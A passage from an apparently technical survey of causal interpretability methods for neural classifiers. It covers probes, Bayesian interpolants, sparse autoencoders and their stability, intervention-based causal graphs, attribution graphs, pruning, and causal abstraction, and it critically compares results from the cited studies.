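which leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. A neuron is the special case in which v has a single nonzero entry. Some variables need more than one number, in which case one can use a subspace spanned by several directions and replace the part of h that lies in it. Researchers can also learn a rotation of the activation space that fits a proposed causal model.

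Researchers often use labelled examples to find a direction. They collect images with and without a concept, such as stripes, and train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weights give the direction. A method called TCAV then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement along that direction. Because researchers choose the concept first, they don't have to guess what the variable means. The drawback, as Sharma notes, is that the cues a network relies on may be peculiar to the dataset or hard to list in advance.

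Labelled concepts can also fail because a network may contain information it doesn't use, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present. In network A, d is 1 whenever x₁ is on and −1 when only x₂ is on, so a probe can tell from d without error whether x₁ is on, but setting d never changes the label. Harradon and colleagues found a similar case in a pedestrian detector, where a feature that picked out feet had an average effect of less than 0.001 on the output, compared with 0.17 for the strongest feature.

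### Bayesian interpolants

An earlier proposal picks a few neurons from thousands by looking for a condition that links the input to the label. In logic, if A implies B, a Craig interpolant is a statement I such that A implies I, I implies B, and I uses only vocabulary that A and B share. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, replaced implication with probability. A is the input, B is the predicted label, and I is a condition on a chosen set of variables, usually the units of a hidden layer, such that

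P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

The condition is a list of bounds, such as "unit 42 is at most 0.2 and unit 76 is at least 3.5". For each unit, the algorithm finds upper and lower bounds that hold for the image and for a minimum share of the images with the same label. It picks the bound that best predicts the label, then adds more until the combination is precise enough.

McMillan tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For images labelled 7, the condition needed about three of the 4,732 units in a hidden layer on average, and it predicted the label with 98 per cent precision. However, each condition held for only about 12 per cent of the images labelled 7. Each one explains a single image and some similar ones, so a causal model of the whole class would need many conditions.

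McMillan then applied the method again to find pixels that predict the bounds on the hidden units. The resulting conditions used 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average and predicted the label with 99.6 per cent precision. The precision figure covers only about half of the 1,000 conditions tested, because the rest held for none of the 40,000 held-out images.

McMillan cautions that these explanations are statistical and not causal, since the units may merely be correlated with the output. In Network A, for example, the condition d ≥ 0.5 is a perfect interpolant on the input (1, 0), because the input guarantees it and every input that meets it gets label 1, yet d has no effect on the label. P(B | I) resembles β, the second part of the goodness of an explanation, but it measures how often the label accompanies the stated facts, not how often the label results when someone sets them.

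### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, or dictionary:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z holds the strength of each feature, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at 0. The function σ helps with the second goal, and in the common TopK version it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to 0. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a classifier of news articles. It has 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active for each token (a word or part of a word).

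The value of feature j is zⱼ. To set it, one changes zⱼ, computes the reconstruction ĥ, and passes ĥ to the rest of the network. Because the reconstruction is imperfect even without an edit, the right baseline is a run with the unedited reconstruction. Sharma's tests included this baseline.

A feature can split into several narrower ones. Sharma examined eight features closely, and two responded to landing gear, one only on Boeing 737s and the other only on Dash 8s. Two more responded to fuselage windows, one on business jets and the other on airliners. Setting the 737 landing-gear feature to 0 would not show how the network classifies aircraft in general when it detects no landing gear. That feature also sometimes responded to engines, so features in this dictionary could still have mixed meanings.

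In a related failure called absorption, a narrow feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both apply. A "dog" feature might stay at 0 on pictures of dalmatians because a "dalmatian" feature already covers them. A causal model that used "dog" as a variable would then be wrong about dalmatians. The researcher's choice of dictionary size also influences which features appear.

### How much of the label the features preserve

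Researchers test whether a set of features is sufficient by replacing the activations with their reconstruction from those features and counting how often the label stays the same. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven language models, each adapted to four classification tasks. They used each method to describe a late layer with 20 concepts. The table averages each model's results over the four tasks and gives the range across models. The "flipped" column covers only inputs on which the removed concept was active.

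| Method | Labels kept (%) | Labels flipped by removing one concept (%) | Inputs on which a concept is active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8 | 2.4–3.7 | 100 |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7 | 7.3–33.8 | 39–62 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 88.9–98.5 | 2.0–16.0 | 18–45 |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4 | 9.9–17.6 | 8–10 |

ICA is an older statistical method for finding independent components. HI-Concept's training rewards concepts that affect the label. Le Bail and colleagues propose ClassifSAE, which trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the model's labels from a subset of the autoencoder's features.

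Checking that the variables preserve the classifier's label is a weak test by itself. ICA usually passes it, even though all its concepts are active on every input and removing one rarely has much effect. HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effects on the label in most of the models, but they were harder to name than ClassifSAE's because the sentences that activated each one had less in common.

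A small group of features can make a better variable than any of its members, because removing one feature may do little when others carry the same evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore removed selected features together. Across 12 combinations of task and autoencoder in language models, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In one case, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

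In image models, accuracy depends on how much of the network the features replace. Chatzoudis and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from sparse features of its input. Their version also uses features from earlier layers. They tested two CLIP models that cut images into patches of different sizes. In the model with larger patches, they replaced the feedforward part of all 12 blocks. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed at about 80 per cent when they did this only for the token that summarises the image, but fell to 68.9 per cent when they also did it for every image patch, because errors built up from layer to layer.

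Many studies report the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, but this figure can mislead. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error measures distance in activation space, not whether the reconstruction still predicts a given target. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a severe case in DINOv2, a widely used image model, where a single direction held 96.2 per cent of the variance in the activations for image patches. Their autoencoder explained 98.7 per cent of the total variance but missed 34 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

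A reconstruction can also explain most of the variance and preserve the model's output. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which studies a transformer that predicts the course of patients' diseases, reports that its reconstructions explained more than 99.7 per cent of the variance in each of two layers and preserved about 98 per cent of the model's top predictions.

### Whether the same features return

Training starts from random weights, so a second autoencoder trained on the same data may learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with different starting weights shared only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

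Image models have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 and matched features between runs to maximize their similarity. The average similarity was about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. They interpreted this as roughly half the concepts reappearing, but the average would be the same if every feature reappeared with a similarity of about 0.5.

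Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and they reported much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed in *Ablating Archetypes* that Fel and colleagues' runs had started from identical dictionaries, so the dictionaries already matched before training. When they started runs from different dictionaries on a small language model, the remedy produced less agreement than ordinary training. The average distance between matching features was about 0.35 with the remedy and 0.17 without it.

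The evidence is mixed on whether the most important features are also the stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But Delisle and Tan, also working with GPT-2, ranked features by how much the model's error rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

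The two findings are probably compatible. Delisle and Tan trace their result to about 1 per cent of the features, which together reconstruct one dominant direction in a different way in each run. Across the whole dictionary, they find a weak positive link between importance and stability. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled stable and unstable features at random, so this small group would have had little effect on their averages.

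That small group is a serious problem for causal models, because a researcher who wants a few influential variables will pick from the top of such a ranking. To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected language models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. In DINOv2, it barely improved the reconstruction, reducing the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction from 34.3 to 33.3 per cent.

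Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, which differ from run to run, still span roughly the same subspace. When individual features do not recur across runs, a subspace may therefore be the better variable.

### Whether the names hold

Autoencoder features come without names, so a person or a language model usually names each one by describing what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. One way to test a name is to check whether new inputs that fit it also activate the feature.

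Some names fail this test completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the published name "web development instructions". Texts written to match that name did not activate the feature at all, because it responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature supposedly detected third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses these cases to show the advantages of its own naming tool, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

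Delisle and Tan had one language model name the 100 most important features and another use the names to predict when each feature would be active. For Pythia-1.4B, a mid-sized language model, the predictions scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the dominant direction raised the score to 0.73. So names for the most influential features can be almost worthless when an autoencoder has a dominant direction, and only moderately reliable when it does not.

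Kerrigan and colleagues gave their news classifier's features to five doctoral students who study interpretability. Some of the students found features they could not interpret or reproduce with their own test sentences, partly because the tool showed only a few words around each activation, while the features also depended on the rest of the article.

These tests all check when a feature is active. In a causal model, setting the feature must also have the right effect, which a correct name does not guarantee. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a learned feature's direction can exactly match a true feature even when the encoder fails to activate the learned feature in the true feature's presence.

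Delisle and Tan tested whether setting features changes a language model's preference for "is" or "are" after a subject. They chose five of the 50 most important features and gave them the values they take in a sentence whose subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse. A trial succeeded if this switched the preferred verb and values from a sentence that differed only in a non-subject noun did not. In three models with a dominant direction, the success rate was 0 per cent. Excluding the features aligned with that direction raised it to between 4 and 32 per cent. In a fourth model, which did not have this problem, the rate was about 64 per cent with or without the exclusion.

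## Finding the links by intervening inside the network

After choosing the variables, a researcher has to find out how they affect one another and the label. The network's own equations relate neurons, not variables such as "head" or "outline of a person", so the equations for those variables usually have to come from experiments. In each experiment, the researcher overwrites one variable, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records how the later variables and the label change.

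Some of these methods assume that the causal model's arrows follow the order of the network's layers, and use experiments only to measure how strong each link is. Others use the experiments to determine which arrows to keep.

### From feature images to a Bayesian network

Harradon and colleagues built a model with several levels of learned features between the image and the label. They first trained small autoencoders on the activations at several depths of an image classifier. They report using three or four per network, although their results for one network list five levels. Each autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a set of feature images, which show where each feature appears in the picture, and then decodes these images back into activations.

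Training minimises a sum of three losses. If a stands for the activations, c for the coder, d for the decoder and r for the rest of the network, the sum is

L = λ₁ |d(c(a)) − a| + λ₂ KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a)))) + λ₃ L_int

The λ₁ term is the shallow loss, which penalises any difference between the original and decoded activations. The λ₂ term is the deep loss, which compares the network's output probabilities with and without the autoencoder. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and increases as they differ more. L_int is the interpretability loss, which favours feature images that are mostly zero, spatially smooth and independent of one another.

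Harradon and colleagues made λ₂ much larger than λ₁. This lets the autoencoder alter the activations slightly as long as the classification stays the same, which leaves room for more readable features. They set the three weights by changing them by factors of ten until the output looked reasonable.

They trained the shallowest autoencoder first, inserted it into the network, and then trained the next one on the resulting activations. Once all the autoencoders were in place, they ran images through the network and independently set each feature image to zero with probability 0.1. They dropped feature images that barely varied, averaged each remaining one into a single number, and sorted these numbers into two bins, high and low. Two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under the model.

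They fitted a Bayesian network to the resulting table, which has a row for each run and a column for each feature. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has its own table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). For example, if "head" and "arm" are the parents of "outline", the row for "head high, arm low" holds the share of runs with those values in which "outline" was high.

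Heads and arms usually appear together in photographs, so without the random zeroing this row would have hardly any data. The zeroing also helps separate the effect of "head" on "outline" from the tendency of both to be high in pictures of people.

### Ranking features by their expected effect

Harradon and colleagues then used the fitted model to rank the features. The effect of setting feature X to x on an outcome y is

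Effect(x → y) = P(y | do(X = x), Z′) − P(y | Z′)

Here do(X = x) marks an intervention, Z is everything observed about the case, and Z′ is the part of Z that is not downstream of X. The expected causal effect averages this over the values that X may have had, given all the evidence:

Expected effect = Σₓ P(X = x | Z) · Effect(x → y)

Suppose "outline" is high in half of all images. The network reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9 when "outline" is high and 0.1 when it is low, and nothing else affects both "outline" and the report. The overall probability of "pedestrian" is 0.5, so setting "outline" to high has an effect of +0.4 and setting it to low has an effect of −0.4. Given the evidence that the network reported a pedestrian, "outline" was high with probability 0.9, so the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. With no evidence, the two effects cancel and the expected effect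 is 0.

The scores therefore depend on both the evidence and how common the label is. In this example, even a feature that completely determined the label would score only 0.5. The table shows results for VGG16, a convolutional network that Harradon and colleagues had trained to detect pedestrians. It lists the strongest feature at each level and the feature for feet.

| Level (0 is nearest the image) | Feature | Expected causal effect |
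|---|---|---|
| 4 | strongest at this level | 0.175 |
| 3 | outline of a person (strongest at this level) | 0.097 |
| 2 | strongest at this level | 0.057 |
| 1 | strongest at this level | 0.028 |
| 0 | strongest at this level | 0.017 |
| 3 | feet | 0.0007 |

For one photograph, the outline feature had the largest effect of any feature, 0.13. Harradon and colleagues infer that the classifier's output may not depend much on whether feet are visible. The outline and feet features can be compared fairly because both are at the same level.

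Comparisons across levels are less reliable because effects multiply along a chain of two-valued variables. If one feature raises the probability of a second by 0.8, and the second raises the probability of the label by 0.8, the first raises the label's probability by only 0.64. Sorting values into bins weakens each link by discarding information, so early features may score low partly because more links separate them from the label.

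Harradon and colleagues assumed the structure of the model and fitted only the probabilities. Every feature has an arrow to every feature in the next level, and no arrow skips a level. In place of the pixels, the first level has the image's true class and any other labels as parents.

The ban on skipping levels could cause errors. An early feature might change where a second-level feature appears in the picture without changing its average. If the position matters to the third level, the early feature has an influence that the graph cannot represent. Harradon and colleagues don't report how often the fitted model predicts the network's label, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

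### Filters as variables and regressions as equations

Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, ran such a check on a similar model. The variables in their model are the filters of a convolutional network, with an arrow from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. They reduced each filter's map to one number, its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). To include the effects of interventions, they zeroed a random 10 per cent of the filters in a layer and recorded the later layers.

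They could not use probability tables because there are too many filters. In VGG19, a larger relative of VGG16, one layer of 512 filters receives input from 256 others, so each filter's table would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, or about 10⁷⁷, even if each variable had only two values. Instead, they fitted a linear regression for each filter to predict its number from the numbers in the previous layer.

To check the result, they ran pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, through the regressions alone. The last column of the table follows from the two accuracies, because if one model is right more often than the other, the share of pictures on which the two models give different answers must be at least the difference in their accuracies.

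| Network | Network's accuracy (%) | Causal model's accuracy (%) | Images on which they must differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 91.0 | 90.2 | at least 0.8 |
| LeNet-5 | 70.6 | 83.0 | at least 12.4 |
| ResNet-32 | 92.4 | 72.7 | at least 19.7 |

Only the VGG19 figure supports Narendra and colleagues' description of these accuracies as satisfactory. The causal model of LeNet-5 is right more often than LeNet-5 itself, which is a fault because a model meant to explain the network should repeat its mistakes. The causal model of ResNet-32 may be so inaccurate because its graph has arrows only between neighbouring layers, which leaves out the connections that carry activations past some layers. Even for VGG19, the causal model and the network could differ on up to 18.8 per cent of images if they made their mistakes on different ones.

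Narendra and colleagues also tried reducing each filter's output to a single bit. The best method predicted these bits with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent, yet the whole causal model classified images less accurately than random guessing. They attribute this to the information lost in the reduction. Errors can also build up, since at that accuracy a layer of 512 filters has about seven wrong bits, which feed into the next layer. The result also casts some doubt on Harradon and colleagues' use of two bins, although their autoencoders had first reduced each layer to a few features.

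Narendra and colleagues used the regressions to rank VGG19's filters by how far the causal model's accuracy fell when they set each filter to zero. They don't compare this ranking with the effect of zeroing the same filters in VGG19 itself, which would have tested the ranking directly.

### Removing filters

In *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hichem Debbi (2021) looks for the filters in a network that caused a given label. He gives each filter a degree of responsibility, a graded version of Halpern and Pearl's notion of a cause. The method then projects these degrees back onto the picture and, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, returns the regions with the most blame as the explanation.

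*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) tests each filter by removing it and leaving the others unchanged. The filter's score is P − P′, where P is the probability the network originally gives to its predicted class and P′ is the probability of that class after the removal. If the score is positive, the filter is a cause of the prediction. Debbi applies this test to the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to the most complex features, and uses the distribution of scores to detect images that an attacker has altered to fool the network.

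This test takes one extra run per filter and requires no fitting. But it applies the lawyers' test to a probability, so it has the same problem with redundant evidence. In network B, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), both hidden neurons are at 1 on the input (1, 1), and removing either one leaves the label at 1. A real classifier might give a class a probability of 0.99 with two such filters and 0.98 with one. Each filter would then score 0.01, although together they could be all the evidence for the class. Halpern's 2015 definition handles this case by counting the pair as the cause.

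*SUNY* (2023) makes the related criticism that Debbi's 2021 method covers only one of necessity and sufficiency. Its alternative considers how a filter or pixel region acts together with others. Debbi's test also leaves out links between filters, because it measures only each filter's effect on the output.

### Weakening connections

Overwriting a neuron changes everything the neuron affects. To measure a single link, one can change the connection instead. If a later neuron computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, setting w₁ to 0 removes the influence of a₁ on that neuron but not on the others.

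Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use this kind of intervention to decide which nodes belong in the graph. They start from one class and work backwards:

1. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, multiply its connection to the class by a factor β, which is 0 to cut the connection or a fraction to weaken it.
2. Record how the score for the class changes over many images.
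3. Use a statistical test at the 5 per cent level to decide whether the average change differs from zero.
4. Keep the neurons whose connections raise the score, and set aside those that lower it or make no difference.
5. Move back one layer and repeat, changing only the connections that lead to neurons already in the graph.

For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the graph for the digit 3 had eight relevant filters in the second convolutional layer. Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the graph depends on β. In 1,000 runs with values of β between about 0.01 and 0.5 on four larger networks, 98 to 100 per cent of the nodes appeared every time.

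They also masked the neurons with the largest effects in four networks trained on ImageNet. In each network, accuracy on the class in question dropped sharply after they masked less than 20 per cent of these neurons. This indicates that the neurons matter, but they didn't mask equally many random neurons as a control, so some of the drop could have come from masking any neurons at all.

The statistical test can put unimportant neurons in the graph, because with enough images even a tiny effect is statistically significant. It can also include neurons that have no effect. If a layer has 1,000 such neurons, about 50 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance, and roughly half of those will appear to contribute to the class. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they don't aim for variables that people can interpret. Their graph shows which neurons a class depends on, but not what those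 neurons represent.

### Intervening only on the input

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing internal variables by removing the hidden layers from the model. What remains is the effect of each input on each output, which they define as

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

This average causal effect compares the average output when input i is set to α with a baseline, which is the average output over all the values input i might be set to. The method approximates the average output from the mean and covariance of the inputs and the curvature of the network, so there is no need to run the network on the whole dataset for each α. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers, a further approximation for large inputs reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

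One test of the method used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. Only the first three items determined the correct class, but the method gave the third a score of zero. That score was right for this network, because replacing the third item with noise changed none of a million predictions. Integrated Gradients had given the same item a positive score. The method did less well on the first two items, scoring the second above the first even though noise in the first changed 1,956 predictions and noise in the second changed only nine.

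An input's average effect cannot show how the network works inside. If all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely in networks A and B, setting x₁ to 1 gives an average label of 1, and setting it to 0 gives 1/2. The baseline is the mean of these, 3/4, so the score for x₁ = 1 is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. Both x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 have this score in both networks, even though x₁ pre-empts x₂ in A.

Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, also intervene only on the input, but they record the activations in every layer. Their method, TRACER, replaces some input features with a baseline value, then measures how similar the layers' activations are using centred kernel alignment. This measure runs from 0 for unrelated activations to 1 for activations that differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. TRACER merges neighbouring layers into one node when their similarity exceeds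 a threshold.

For a digit that AlexNet classified, eight layer outputs formed four nodes in a single chain. Diallo and colleagues used such groupings to design smaller networks. The smallest had 0.06 million parameters and an accuracy of 99.48 per cent, compared with 11.7 million and 99.64 per cent for AlexNet.

The compression shows that AlexNet has far more capacity than digit recognition needs, but not that the links are causal. TRACER links neighbouring groups of layers by definition, and adds links between distant layers that have similar activations. It never changes one node to see what happens to the next. Each node is also a group of whole layers, and nobody can say what it represents.

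Intervening only on the input can also miss links whose effects cancel each other, such as the two links through which x₁ acts in network A when the input is (1, 1).

### Choosing the replacement value

Every intervention sets a variable to a new value, and the choice of value can create or hide a link. The common options are zero, the variable's average over many inputs, and the value it takes on another input.

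Suppose that a neuron h equals 3 on half of all inputs and 5 on the other half, and that three later quantities depend on it:

- a = ReLU(h − 4)
- b = ReLU(2 − h)
- c = ReLU(h − 4) + ReLU(4 − h)

On ordinary inputs, *a* is 0 when *h* is 3 and 1 when *h* is 5, while *b* is always 0 and *c* is always 1. The table shows how much *a*, *b* and *c* each change when a researcher overwrites *h* on an input where it is 5.

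| Replacement for h | Change in a | Change in b | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| Average (4) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Value from an input where h = 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from an input where h = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting h to zero makes the only real link look like the weakest of the three. Setting it to its average removes the false link to b but not the one to c, because h never equals 4 on a real input. Copying h from another input gives the right answer for all three links if h differs on that input, but finds no links if it doesn't. A researcher therefore has to choose that input carefully or average over many inputs.

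Zero is a better intervention value for some variables than for others. A feature in a sparse autoencoder is zero on most inputs, so setting it to zero usually means the feature is absent. The same applies to the feature images of Harradon and colleagues. But if a filter or neuron is never near zero, as in the table, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value they never normally receive.

The same problem arises with inputs. A zero pixel is black if a program codes brightness from 0 to 1, but mid-grey if it codes brightness from −1 to 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject fixed baselines for a similar reason, citing earlier work which found that such baselines make scores depend on how one shifts or scales the input. They write that the baseline would ideally lie on the network's decision boundary, where the prediction is neutral. As a practical substitute, they average over all possible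 settings. Diallo and colleagues also note that the baseline can matter a great deal, and they intend theirs to be neutral.

Ahmad and colleagues report that their graphs are stable across different factors, but all these factors move a signal towards zero, only by different amounts. The test therefore shows that the strength of the intervention makes little difference. It doesn't show whether the graphs would stay stable if the intervention used the average or values from other images instead of zero.

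Even a value copied from the network's run on another input can create an impossible state if the other variables stay unchanged. In network A, h₁ and h₂ are each 1 on some inputs but never on the same one. If a researcher runs the network on (0, 1) and copies in the value of h₁ from (1, 0), both are 1 and their sum is 2, which no input of 0s and 1s can produce.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

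The methods so far need at least one extra run for each variable they change. A sparse autoencoder may have thousands of features in each layer, and the number of possible links between two layers is the product of their sizes. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2024, estimates the effects from gradients instead.

The quantity to estimate is the indirect effect, which is the part of an input's influence that passes through a given feature. Let s be the score that the network gives to a label, or the difference between the scores of two labels. Let z be the feature's value on the input x, and z′ its value on a comparison input. The indirect effect is

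IE = s(x, with z set to z′) − s(x)

The input remains x, so any change in the score must have come through the feature. If the score were a straight-line function of the feature, the effect would equal the slope times the distance moved, which gives the approximation

IE ≈ (∂s/∂z) · (z′ − z)

Running the network once on each input gives all the values of z and z′, and one backward pass gives all the slopes. The amount of computation is therefore almost the same for ten features as for ten thousand.

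The approximation is inaccurate when the slope changes between z and z′. In the example with h, the slopes of a, b and c at h = 5 are 1, 0 and 1. For a change from 5 to 3, the estimated effects are therefore −2, 0 and −2, but the true effects are −1, 0 and 0. A more accurate version averages the slope at several points between z and z′. For c, the slope is 1 over the first half of the change and −1 over the second, so the average is 0, which gives the correct effect. Each point requires an additional pass.

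The same reasoning gives the strength of a link. If an earlier feature u affects the score through a later feature v, the contribution of that link is approximately

(∂s/∂v) · (∂v/∂u) · (u′ − u)

Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the graph also needs error terms. An error term is the difference between a layer's real activations and their reconstruction. Adding it back restores the network's exact behavior, and treating it as a node lets researchers measure how much of the label depends on something the features don't capture.

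*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, whose links come from a related calculation. The researcher replaces a language model's feedforward blocks with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns and a few other parts at their values on the input. The total input to each feature is then a weighted sum of earlier features and error terms, plus a constant. The strength of a link is the earlier feature's value times a fixed weight.

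These strengths account exactly for how a feature's input arose in one case. They are less reliable for predicting the effect of setting the earlier feature to a different value, because that would also change the attention patterns.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a mechanism researchers already know, so the graph can be compared with the right answer. A post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's downstream links predict whether intervening on the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

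### What pruning removes

A graph with every measured link would be unreadable, so researchers keep only the nodes and links whose effects exceed a threshold. They then check how much of the original behaviour the pruned graph retains:

share retained = (s_graph − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here s_full is the score in the intact network, s_graph is the score when everything outside the graph is set to its replacement value, and s_empty is the score when every node is set to its replacement value.

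For example, suppose that s_full is 10, s_empty is 0, and the contributions simply add up. One feature contributes 4, eight features contribute 0.5 each, and the error term contributes 2. A threshold of 1 removes the eight small features, which together contribute as much as the large one. The large feature and the error term remain, and they retain 60 per cent of the score. The error term doesn't correspond to a named concept, so the graph explains 40 per cent of the score in terms that a person can understand.

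A high share can mislead too. If the pruned features had lowered the score, removing them raises it, and the share can exceed 100 per cent. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so a graph can retain nearly all of the score even though it omits several large effects.

Error terms may have to account for a large part of an image classifier's behavior. The CLIP model that Chatzoudis and colleagues studied lost much of its accuracy when transcoders handled every image patch, so a graph that covered the patches would need its error terms to make up that loss.

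Pruning can also remove a variable that is inactive on one input but affects the label on others. In network A on the input (1, 1), h₂ is 0. If the replacement value is also 0, the measured effect of h₂ is zero and pruning removes it. The remaining graph runs from x₁ through h₁ to the label and retains 100 per cent of the score. But it predicts label 0 for the input (0, 1), where the network gives label 1 because of h₂. If the replacement value comes from (0, 1) instead, h₂ changes from 0 to 1 and stays in the graph. A causal model of the classifier therefore has to combine measurements from many inputs.

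This adds nodes and links, which makes a full account of a large network a distant goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also gives other reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams study large language models, whose outputs are far more varied than a classifier's labels, so their experience doesn't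 show whether a nearly complete graph is feasible for a small classifier.

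## Testing a proposed model by swapping internal values

The methods above measure the links inside a network, and a person must then work out what the resulting graph means. Researchers can instead start by writing down a small causal model that would do the network's task, with intermediate variables whose meanings are already known. They then check whether the network contains parts that behave like those variables.

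*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides this work into three stages: state a causal model as a hypothesis, look for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and test the alignment with interventions. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, the last two and then the first, or all three in one step. These procedures all give the same sums, so the output alone can't show which one the network uses.

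The hypothesis must specify a value for every intermediate variable on every input. A program can calculate these values for sums, or for sentences built from templates. For photographs, someone would usually have to label each image, for instance by whether it shows an ear. This is probably one reason the experiments below all use numbers, symbols or text.

### When one causal model is an abstraction of another

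Causal abstraction requires a simple model to predict the effects of interventions on its intermediate variables as well as on the input. The idea goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, who asked when two causal models can both be right about the same system at different levels of detail. Their definition uses two maps:

- The state map τ takes a complete state of the detailed model, with a value for every variable, and returns a state of the simple model.
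- The intervention map ω takes an intervention on the detailed model and returns an intervention on the simple one.

The two maps must agree. One can intervene in the detailed model, let it run and translate the resulting state with τ. Or one can translate the intervention with ω and solve the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same place. For a deterministic network L and a simple model H, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

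τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network after intervention i. The condition applies to every intervention that ω covers. Rubenstein and colleagues' version compares probability distributions, because their exogenous variables are random. They also require that every intervention on the simple model correspond to at least one on the detailed model, and that ω preserve order. If one intervention extends another by setting additional variables, its translation must extend the other's translation or equal it.

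Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol as an example of a failed abstraction. Studies of how total cholesterol affects heart disease gave contradictory results because the total is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total but opposite outcomes. An intervention on total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and a causal model with the total as its only intermediate variable cannot be an abstraction of one that contains both types.

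Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). Each variable in the simple model gets its own group of variables in the detailed model. The groups do not overlap, and a function converts each group's values into a value of its simple variable. Detailed variables outside every group are dropped. This assignment, the alignment, determines both τ and ω. Many interventions on a network have no counterpart in the simple model. For example, overwriting half the neurons in a group may not fix the value of any simple variable.

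Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging groups of the rest, and merging values. One of their examples is a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

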